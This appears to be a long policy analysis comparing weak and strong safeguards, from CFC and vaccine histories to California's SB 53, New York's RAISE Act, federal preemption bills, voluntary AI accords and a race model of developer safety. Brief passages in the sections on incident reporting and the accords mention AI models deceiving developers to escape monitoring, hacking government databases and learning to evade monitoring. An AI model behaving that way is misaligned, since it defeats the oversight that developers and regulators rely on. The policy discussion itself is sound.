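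Producers of CFCs could also make money from a ban. DuPont, the largest, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. It was developing substitutes, and a worldwide phase-out would create a market for these and keep competitors from selling the cheaper old gases. A company that made a single hazardous chemical had no such reason to support stricter rules. Tens of thousands of chemicals were on the market, and the EPA could expect a new opponent each time it tried to restrict one.

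The treaty was also much easier to change. Its supporters had expected from the start to amend it, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Montreal Protocol*. Member countries could make deeper cuts in the chemicals already covered through an "adjustment", which took effect without each country ratifying it. Only larger changes, such as adding new chemicals, needed ratification. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) approved the London amendment and noted that the adjustment needed no approval. Fixing the American chemicals law, by contrast, took a new act of Congress.

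Countries outside the treaty had reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so countries without their own factories risked losing their supply. In London, the members also created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes and gave them ten extra years to do so. China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's population, had not joined at that time, but both did within about two years.

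The same chemicals law that failed against asbestos worked against CFCs, at least where manufacturers could easily replace them. In 1978 the EPA used it to ban most spray cans that contained CFCs. The availability of substitutes may therefore have mattered as much as how the law and the treaty were written. With only two cases and so many differences between them, nobody can rank the causes with confidence. Even a flexible treaty would probably have tightened slowly if refrigerators had needed CFCs. But DuPont's change of position would also have had less effect if dozens of countries had needed to ratify every new cut.

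### Two vaccines with warning signs

In 2015, officials had to decide whether to use two vaccines that each protected some people but had shown signs in trials that they might harm others. Officials waited on one and went ahead with the other.

RTS,S was the first malaria vaccine to complete large trials. Researchers tested it on about 15,500 children in seven African countries. Among children who got their first dose at five months or older, four doses prevented 36 percent of malaria cases over about four years. But vaccinated children had more meningitis. Vaccinated girls also died at nearly twice the rate of unvaccinated girls, although the numbers were small enough that this could have been chance.

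In October 2015, advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended pilot programmes before wider use of the vaccine. The pilots began in Malawi, Ghana and Kenya in 2019 and had reached more than 800,000 children by October 2021. The vaccine reduced hospital admissions for severe malaria by about 30 percent, and neither danger appeared. The WHO then recommended it for children in areas with substantial malaria. In 2023, the WHO also recommended a second vaccine, R21, which is cheaper and easier to produce in large quantities.

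The delay was very harmful if the vaccine could have been produced in time. One set of models published in 2016 suggested that it would prevent about 480 deaths for every 100,000 fully vaccinated children in places with a lot of malaria. Suppose a million children a year could have received it over those six years. Without the wait, another 5.2 million would have had it by late 2021, and about 25,000 fewer would have died. (The real figure depends on how fast the manufacturer could have expanded production.)

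That doesn't mean the pilots were a mistake. If the vaccine had doubled the death rate among girls, giving it to millions would have been a disaster, and only a larger study could settle the question. But as with the forest owner deciding whether to clear her land, waiting was valuable only to the extent that somebody was learning from it. The first child in the pilots received a dose three and a half years after the advisers called for the pilots. Organisers spent that time raising money and making plans, and learned almost nothing about the vaccine's safety.

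The dengue vaccine Dengvaxia had the opposite result. Dengue comes in four types, and a second infection is often more dangerous than the first. Some scientists feared that the vaccine would act like a first infection in children who had never had dengue, making their first real infection as dangerous as a second. In the third year of one trial, vaccinated children under six were hospitalized with dengue more often than unvaccinated children of the same age. The manufacturer, Sanofi, therefore sought approval only for people aged nine and over. The Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren in April 2016 and reached more than 800,000.

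In November 2017, Sanofi announced that a new analysis had confirmed the fear. The table shows the share of trial participants aged 9 to 16 who went to hospital with dengue over five years.

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Had dengue before | 0.38% | 1.88% |
| Never had dengue | 1.57% | 1.09% |

The vaccine prevented 15 hospital stays per 1,000 vaccinated children who had already had dengue, and caused about 5 per 1,000 who had never had it. At these rates, it prevents more hospital stays than it causes if more than about 24 percent of the children have had the disease. Most Filipino children of that age had already had it. If 80 percent had, each 1,000 vaccinations prevented about 12 hospital stays and caused about 1.

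The programme may therefore have reduced illness overall, but parents hadn't agreed to that trade. The government stopped the programme in December 2017, and public anger followed. Heidi Larson and colleagues found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93 percent in 2015 to 32 percent in 2018. A large measles outbreak in 2019 killed hundreds of people. Measles vaccination had already been falling for years, so the dengue scandal wasn't the only cause, but it probably contributed.

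Doctors could have tested children's blood for past dengue infection and vaccinated only those who had been infected, as the WHO recommended in 2018. Sanofi later used a newer laboratory method on stored blood samples from its trial to identify who had already been infected. If the Philippines had waited 18 months for that analysis, it could have had most of the benefit and avoided most of the harm.

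### The four facts compared

The table compares the cases on the four facts that decide the legislator's choice. Several entries are judgements that historians could dispute.

| Case | Choice | Protection compared with the fallback | Chance of something better soon | Effect of accepting on that chance | Would the weak offer last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | Some accepted | Large, with quarantine | None | Raised it in the long run | Yes, until a person caught smallpox |
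| Baruch Plan | Refused the Soviet ban | Probably negative for the United States | Close to none | Probably little | It may never have been genuine |
| Partial test ban | Refused in 1959, accepted in 1963 | Large for fallout, small for the arms race | Low | Probably lowered it | Yes, for four years |
| Chemicals law | Accepted | Small | Unclear | Probably lowered it | Unclear |
| Montreal Protocol | Accepted | Moderate | Low in 1987 | Raised it | Probably |
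| RTS,S | Postponed | Moderate, with a possible danger | Good within a decade | Little | Yes |
| Dengvaxia | Accepted | Positive for most, negative for some | Good within two years | Lowered trust in other vaccines | Yes |

How strong a safeguard looked at first was a poor guide to how well it worked. The chemicals law was more ambitious on paper than the Montreal Protocol because it let the EPA ban almost any industrial chemical, while the treaty only halved the use of a few gases and froze the use of some others. The treaty turned out better because its members could change it easily and found reasons to do so.

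The Baruch Plan also shows that a finished proposal isn't always a credible alternative. The American plan was far more detailed than most proposals people hold out for, and it won ten of twelve votes. But it needed Stalin's consent, and nothing in it made him want to agree. A legislator one vote short is in a much better position to hold out than a negotiator whose only opponent has decided against any deal.

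Both vaccines were likely to remain available, so officials who waited could lose time but not access to the vaccine. A short wait was therefore attractive when a study could answer an important question, but every month of waiting without such a study was wasted. The Philippines should have waited about 18 months for an answer, while the malaria pilots should have started much sooner.

A better safeguard often came too late for many of the people at risk. The Montreal Protocol was strengthened in less than three years, and an improved dengue vaccine and the R21 malaria vaccine each took seven or eight. But reform of the chemicals law took 40 years, vaccination against smallpox took 75, and the full test ban is still not in force 63 years after the partial one. The legislator's calculation covers 13 years. If disclosure led to a better safeguard as slowly as the chemicals law did, she would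 have only disclosure for that whole period.

### What these cases leave out

People remember cases like these because their outcomes were dramatic. Nearly every discussion of environmental treaties mentions Montreal because it succeeded so well, and the chemicals law became notorious because it failed so badly. Historians rarely study weak measures that did a little good and then stayed the same for decades. These seven choices can therefore show how a weak measure gets stuck or improves, but not how often either happens.

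We also can't know what would have happened if Kennedy had refused the partial test ban treaty. A full ban might have followed within a year or two, or open-air testing might have continued through the 1960s and historians might now blame him for demanding too much. The records are consistent with both outcomes, so people tend to imagine the one that supports their existing preference for compromising or holding out.

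Zaidi and Dafoe face this problem in their study of the Baruch Plan. They treat the episode as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the result, and they advise readers to pay more attention to how people made decisions than to how things ended. That advice suits the other cases too. Readers can reasonably learn from Baruch's overselling of the veto, whatever would have happened to a plan without it. They can also learn from the secrecy that protected the Air Force's earthquake estimate, since an error that no outsider could check would have been harmful in any negotiation.

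The most serious limitation of these cases is that none of the threats ruled out a second attempt. Smallpox returned to Boston nine years later, and the town's doctors could use what they had learned. Asbestos killed a great many people while Congress put off reform, but Congress could still pass it. Even the ozone layer thinned slowly enough for negotiators to sign a treaty that was too weak to save it and strengthen the treaty later.

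Nuclear weapons came closest to being an exception, which makes the historical record harder to interpret. Even if the failure to control them in 1946 had created a 50 percent chance of a war that would destroy civilisation, anyone writing about it today would be living in a world where that war hadn't happened, so the failure would look survivable. Historians can only partly correct for this by studying near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis.

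Some weak safeguards improved because people learned from harm that had already happened. Dengvaxia's harm led doctors to test children first, and the damage over Antarctica helped persuade governments to tighten the treaty. Safeguards couldn't improve this way after a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

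## Is a weak AI law better than no law?

California comes closest to a real test of the legislator's choice, because its lawmakers lost a strong AI bill and then passed a weak one. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to explain what they are doing about safety.

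Newsom said he shared the bill's aim. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 hearing analysis, *SB 53*, quotes his veto message, in which he agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting but wanted a law based on better evidence about where AI was heading. He then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow their recommendations.

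In July the committee strengthened SB 53 by adding yearly independent audits, which would start only in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers had removed the audits by September. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 13 ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, before the cuts | SB 53, as passed |
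|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Required and published | Required and published |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Release forbidden | Release allowed, with an explanation | Release allowed, with a summary of the risks |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer says whether it has it | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Yearly | Yearly from 2030 | None |
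| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Required | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |

The full duties apply to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. For the smallest of these companies, the maximum fine is less than one day's revenue.

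The change to internal risk assessments was milder than it may look. Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. They must still send the state a summary of the risks from this use, normally every three months, so officials can see those risks even though the public no longer can.

Two changes made the bill stricter. The final version covers disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from 100, and it requires large developers to comply with their published plans.

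### Did asking for more in 2024 pay off?

SB 1047 may have helped to produce SB 53. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and he then chose the experts whose advice SB 53 followed. Vetoing SB 53 as well would have been awkward for him.

The failed bill, SB 1047, may also have delayed a disclosure law that California could have passed in 2024. It already required safety plans, and Wiener could have dropped its other provisions. But nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed a disclosure bill before his experts had recommended one.

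Even if Governor Newsom would have signed a disclosure law in 2024, Californians lost at most a year of disclosure, because most of SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Suppose, as in the legislator's calculation, that disclosure removes 30 percent of the yearly risk and the strong law 90 percent, and that neither law changes once it passes. Adding up the share of risk removed each year for 13 years gives disclosure a score of 3.9 and the strong law 11.7. If the attempt at the strong law fails and disclosure arrives a year late, the score is 3.6. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 4 percent chance of success.

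SB 1047 was probably weaker than that. If it would have removed only 45 percent of the risk, the attempt would have needed about a 13 percent chance of success. That is still low, and the bill arguably had a better chance, since it had reached the governor's desk.

The result depends on the weak option coming back, as it did in California. The same party controlled the legislature there the following year, the same senator was willing to try again, and the governor had promised to act. A member of Congress can't count on any of these. Land-conservation measures defeated in local referendums had a 28 percent chance of returning. If the weak bill had only that chance, the strong law would need about a 27 percent chance of passing to justify holding out for it.

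### What supporters and opponents expected

Gary Marcus backed the weakened SB 1047 partly because he feared that its defeat would persuade people that technology companies always win. Legislators still passed SB 53 within a year of that defeat. But SB 53 lacked the liability provisions that were his main reason for wanting SB 1047, so he could reasonably say that the companies had won most of what they wanted.

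Tech Policy Press had published the opposite worry, that lawmakers would pass a weak bill and consider the matter settled. That worry was about SB 1047, so SB 53 tests it only indirectly. So far, lawmakers elsewhere haven't treated California's law as settling the matter. New York enacted its own law three months later, and Illinois legislators had passed a bill on frontier models by June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

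Some early supporters of SB 53 had reason to regret its final whistleblower terms. The bill they had backed protected contractors, such as outside testers, who may see dangers that a company would rather keep quiet. The September amendments, published only about a week before the hearing, removed that protection. The committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The official list of supporters therefore partly reflected support for the earlier, stronger bill.

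Anthropic was also on that list. It said it would have preferred a federal law but thought AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. It also argued that SB 53 would require what careful developers already did, so competitors couldn't gain an advantage by disclosing less. A company has an interest in backing a law it already obeys, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A disclosure rule improves safety most at companies that, unlike Anthropic, would otherwise publish little.

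The industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 even after the cuts. Three other trade associations said they would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it further. Publishing a safety plan is a minor expense for a company with $500 million in revenue, so some of this opposition was probably aimed at laws that might follow. Opponents who see a disclosure law as a first step towards heavier rules have good reason to fight even a mild one.

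If they do see it that way, their opposition is weak evidence that disclosure leads to stronger rules, because people with money at stake apparently didn't expect it to reduce the pressure for them. But trade associations oppose many rules out of habit, and some of their members mainly wanted to avoid different requirements in every state.

### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53's most important effect so far has been to turn some company promises into legal duties. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's published framework called for safeguards that the company had not put in place. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Because of the law, critics could ask the state's attorney general to seek a fine, whereas a year earlier they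 could only have accused the company of breaking its word.

A company can avoid that risk by promising less. It may weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no minimum standard, so a company can also write a vague framework, which is harder to prove it broke than a demanding one. Public embarrassment may discourage companies from weakening their frameworks, but Marcus had hoped for the threat of a lawsuit.

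Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The September amendments narrowed what counts as an incident. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

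In September 2026, Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* described news of AI models hacking into government databases as increasingly common. Under these definitions, a developer whose model broke into a database and hurt nobody might not have to report it. Regulators most need to hear about such near misses if they want to act before a disaster. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have covered more of them because it counted property damage from a loss of control.

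The first official figures are due from January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin giving the legislature a yearly summary of incidents and the attorney general must begin doing the same for whistleblower reports. Both summaries will be anonymized and aggregated, so it will be hard for outsiders to tell which developers have problems. The Department of Technology must also recommend any changes to the definitions of the models and companies covered.

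These arrangements give California officials their own data and a regular occasion to revisit the law, both of which helped regulators tighten climate rules. But the Department of Technology's yearly review concerns who the law covers, and no agency is responsible for proposing stricter duties. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models, which might eventually have taken on that responsibility.

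SB 53 is probably better than no law, because it adds some protection and takes little away. It does stop California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, but few had the expertise to do so.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill, the original RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

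Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The agreement removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept some stricter terms. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

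California's SB 53 seems to have both helped and hurt New York's bill. Hochul could sign requirements similar to those companies were already preparing to meet in California, and she presented the law as building on that framework. But the milder California law also gave opponents an argument for weakening New York's bill to match. If California had enacted SB 1047, matching its law would have meant accepting stricter rules.

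New York's legislators gave up a strong bill for a weak law that was still slightly better than California's. They could ask for more the following year, and other states could go further. A federal deal that preempts state laws could remove both options.

### Trading state laws for a federal standard

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. Several members of Congress have proposed a bargain in which the federal government would adopt safety rules for frontier developers and the states would lose the power to make their own. This is the hardest version of the legislator's choice, because accepting a weak federal rule could remove stronger state ones.

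The Trump administration first tried to act without Congress, using a December 2025 executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase such laws. It has contested every federal attempt since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

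In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update reported that states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, but couldn't regulate how companies develop AI. The White House reasoned that AI development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security.

That reasoning is partly right. A company that changes how it trains a model to satisfy California will usually sell the same model everywhere, so Californians in effect set policy for Texans. But Texans also get the protection without having passed a law. Cancelling the California rule would remove a safeguard from the whole country, and a federal replacement would have to make up for that entire loss.

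Sponsors and critics of the Obernolte–Trahan bill disagreed even about which state laws it would cancel. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) named two California laws that the June 2026 draft would affect. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other requires large AI companies to mark the images, audio and video their systems generate. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) warned that the wording could also override three state laws on frontier developers. A legislator would have to guess which reading the courts would adopt, and if they adopted DLA Piper's, her vote for the bill might be a vote to cancel SB 53.

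The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal framework for frontier AI introduced so far, but said Congress should not pass it as written. The commentary said a similar bill with a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

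In July the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to have risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits, continually assess risks and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, said in a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte that he had supported the first draft to get a better bill, and that this had worked.

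Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, agreed that the new bill was an improvement but wanted critical changes. The bill still overrode state safeguards, and it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new federal rules.

Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act includes independent audits, which California gave up in 2025. But if the Act's override of state law covered SB 53's whistleblower terms, employees could lose a protection that the federal bill doesn't replace. The bill would be much easier to accept if Congress let states keep any rule that the federal law doesn't match.

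How long a federal law overrides state laws may matter as much as what it overrides. Suppose state laws now remove 20 percent of the yearly risk, and there is a 60 percent chance that states will raise this to 40 percent after a year. A federal law would instead remove 30 percent and stop the states from acting. Over a three-year override, the federal law would remove 0.9 years' worth of risk and the state laws would have removed 0.84 on average, so accepting the federal law is slightly better. Over 13 years, the totals are 3.9 and 4.04, so refusing it is slightly better. These figures assume that Congress never strengthens its own law. A short override also forces Congress to return to the subject, though the companies that benefit from the override will lobby to extend it.

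### Where the bargain stands in December 2026

Congress has not overridden the state laws. SB 53 remains in force, and New York's law is weeks from taking effect. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

Some senators have tried to get federal rules without the trade. On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents threatened national security.

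Roll Call reported that Senator Ted Cruz objected to the bill because he thought it gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also insisted that federal standards for advanced AI must address the "patchwork" of state laws, so for him a federal law had to include the override. He was still working on his own bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

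When Democrats take control of both chambers in January, Cruz will have less power to decide what companies must accept in exchange for a national standard. Some Republicans also want stricter rules than he does. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, has called for mandatory testing before release on national security grounds. The companies will still want a single national standard, and the new majority could demand more for it than the FRONTIER Act offers.

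Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, so investors seem to expect a less friendly Congress. But share prices are a crude guide to the future of AI law, because investors may have been worried about taxes, data centres or something else. President Trump can also still veto a bill that leaves state laws alone.

The legislator can refuse the current bargain fairly safely because she has SB 53 and the RAISE Act to fall back on. She should be more willing to accept it if the courts strike those laws down, or if the bill adds mandatory testing before release, which neither state requires.

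### The White House Accord

The day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Zachary Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to independent audits and to safeguards that keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that the commitments were called "morally binding" at the signing, but no court can enforce a moral obligation.

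The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, six companies agreed to some after meeting the administration's AI task force. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to do the following by 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of their models
- hire an external auditor
- announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls

They also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. By the same date, they will "aim to" have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance, according to a White House statement that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

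Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but hiring one is little evidence that the audit will be good. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline. The companies also choose and pay them. Still, California's lawmakers had thought the auditing industry would need until 2030 to prepare, and the accord brings it six large customers at once. If that business helps competent auditors establish themselves, a later law requiring audits will be easier to carry out.

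The accord could also make such a law less likely. In experiments, voluntary programmes reduced demand for regulation most when every company in an industry had joined, and the accord covers most leading American developers. When reporters asked House Speaker Mike Johnson about legislation that day, he praised the companies' statement of principles and committed Congress only to further deliberation. Trump, asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, said it was because "they're outstanding people".

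Johnson had opposed regulation before the accord existed, so this may not be crowding out, though it looks like it. The accord may have given him a reason to cite without changing his vote. Cruz's stated objections to Warner's bill were also unrelated to the accord.

Others treated the accord as a beginning. According to Roll Call, its text says that governments may eventually want to turn the companies' promises into law. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, said the meeting was a way to start the process, and suggested that companies could work out rules they could accept and then some form of certification. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies approaching enormous stock market launches would put safety ahead of their share price.

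The legislator doesn't have to vote on the accord, and it doesn't cancel state laws or prevent federal ones, so she can welcome it and keep working on her testing bill. She could even copy its commitments into the bill word for word, then add a deadline for the audits and a penalty. The companies would find it hard to call those commitments unworkable after promising to meet them.

California's SB 53 may give the accord some force in the meantime. If a company writes its new controls into the safety framework that the law requires, it must comply with them or risk a fine. It could also break the law by making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. A deal in which Congress overrode SB 53 would remove both legal risks for companies, and so weaken the accord as well.

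### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed another voluntary agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents.

The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The words "where appropriate" also let a company decide that a particular model doesn't need outside testing, so it could release a dangerous model without it and still say it had kept its promise.

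The shared alerts may be more useful. If one developer finds that its model has learned to evade monitoring, others can check their own models before those learn to do the same. The December deadlines under the White House Accord include nothing similar. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, so some of the most important developers and governments have not promised to send warnings.

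## Should people who fear AI back the less reckless developer?

Because laws are weak and developers' safety promises are voluntary, the safety of AI depends heavily on how careful the leading developers choose to be. People who fear AI might therefore want to help the most careful one. They can work for it, invest in it, buy its models instead of a rival's, or defend it in public. But they would then be backing a company that they think could help cause a catastrophe.

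Anthropic justifies its own existence this way. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. For a possible supporter, the argument has four steps:

1. Someone will build powerful AI, whatever this developer does.
2. The danger depends partly on who leads.
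3. This developer is safer than the one that would lead in its place.
4. Support makes it likelier to lead, without speeding everyone up so much that the gain disappears.

A careful developer might also do good by staying close to the most advanced developers without leading them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that the most serious problems may appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If such models prove very dangerous, someone will need access to them to show it. The company admitted that research meant to improve safety could also hasten the release of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only after the gap with the best public models had narrowed.

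Anthropic no longer holds back in that way. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its systems. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this overstates the real productivity gain. A developer that uses its models to build better ones faster gives its rivals a reason to do the same, which makes the fourth step harder to defend than it was in 2022.

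### What support has to achieve

Suppose the risk of disaster is 10 percent if the careful developer leads and 20 percent if anyone else does. The careful developer has a 30 percent chance of leading, so the overall risk is

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

If its supporters together raise that chance to 35 percent, the overall risk falls by half a percentage point, to 16.5 percent. With eight billion lives at stake, that means 40 million fewer expected deaths.

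A stronger careful developer may also make its rivals hurry. If the added competition raises the risk by one percentage point whichever developer leads, the total risk comes to 17.5 percent and the supporters have done net harm. They break even if competition adds half a point. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, as assumed earlier, bringing dangerous AI forward by about three and a half months would also cancel their gain.

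Published safety research could make supporting the developer worthwhile again. If rivals adopted enough of the developer's research to lower everyone's risk by 0.6 points, support would reduce the total risk slightly, to 16.9 percent, even if added competition raised risk by one point.

Some kinds of support add less to the race than others. A business that switches from a reckless developer to a careful one moves money between them, while a new investor adds money to the industry. An engineer who joins the careful developer from a rival slows that rival down, but one who would otherwise have worked outside AI makes the whole field a little faster. A safety researcher's work may lower everyone's risk. It can also make a product easier to sell, as happened with RLHF, but she still has a much better case for joining than someone hired to make models more powerful.

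### Why teams cut corners in a race

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how competition affects safety. Each team in the model has a level of skill at building AI, drawn at random from a range that starts at zero, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, it has a 40 percent chance of success and a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster.

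Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" to mean how much a team minds losing to a rival, which is the same for every team. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to build a successful AI as to build one itself. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are five teams with an enmity of 1, skill ranges from 0 to 2, and nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. That extra chance is worth 0.005 times the safety level, since an AI built by anyone may still fail. But the team would have won a fifth of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of 0.4. In general, as long as the result is below 1,

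safety = range of skill / (enmity × number of teams)

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Together the teams accept a 60 percent chance of a disaster that every one of them wants to avoid.

The table applies the model's formulas to other cases, with the same range of skill.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's skill | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
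|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With a skill range of 4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

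More surprisingly, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. Whether it is riskier for them to know everyone's skill or only their own depends on the case, but knowing everyone's can be safer when skill and enmity both matter little.

William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, gives advice that seems to conflict with this. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he tells racers to keep accurate track of their rivals so that they don't race against imagined competition. His advice and the model's result can both be right. When everyone's skill is known, the leader in the model sets its safety at its lead divided by enmity, so it can be more careful if it learns that it is far ahead, but it cuts corners if it learns that a rival is close behind. On average the second effect is larger. But nobody in the model can stop racing, whereas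 Saunders wants people to know when they can stop.

Anthropic's figures on how fast it builds AI could therefore do harm by alarming its competitors. They could also do good by alarming governments.

Under the same rule, backing the runner-up can raise the risk. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.5, so the risk is 50 percent. Supporters who raise the runner-up's skill by 0.2 shrink the lead to 0.3 and increase the risk to 70 percent. The same help given to the leader would have cut the risk to 30 percent. Supporters of the runner-up would lower the risk only if they raised its skill by more than 1, putting it further ahead than the leader had been.

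All the teams in the model have the same attitude to risk, so it can't show whether a careful developer would behave better. It does show that even a well-meaning developer has a strong reason to cut corners if it believes a rival's victory would be a catastrophe. That belief is also the main reason for backing the careful developer.

### How different are the developers?

Any developer can believe it is the safest, and several seem to have, since distrust of DeepMind led to OpenAI and distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic. At most one can be right, so a supporter needs an independent comparison.

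The best-known scorecard for AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as how a company tests for dangerous abilities and protects whistleblowers. A score of 4 is an A and 0 is an F.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
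| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic came first in five of the six areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment. But in existential safety, the area that matters most to someone who fears extinction, the two companies got the same grade.

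The case for supporting Anthropic depends on who would lead in its place. Its overall score is 0.38 points above OpenAI's and 2.01 above xAI's. These grades measure practices and can't be turned into probabilities. But if, purely for illustration, the gap between Anthropic and xAI meant a difference of 10 percentage points in disaster risk, and smaller gaps counted in proportion, the gap with OpenAI would mean about 2 percentage points. Raising Anthropic's chance of leading by five percentage points at OpenAI's expense would then reduce the risk by only about 0.1 percentage points, which a little extra competition could offset.

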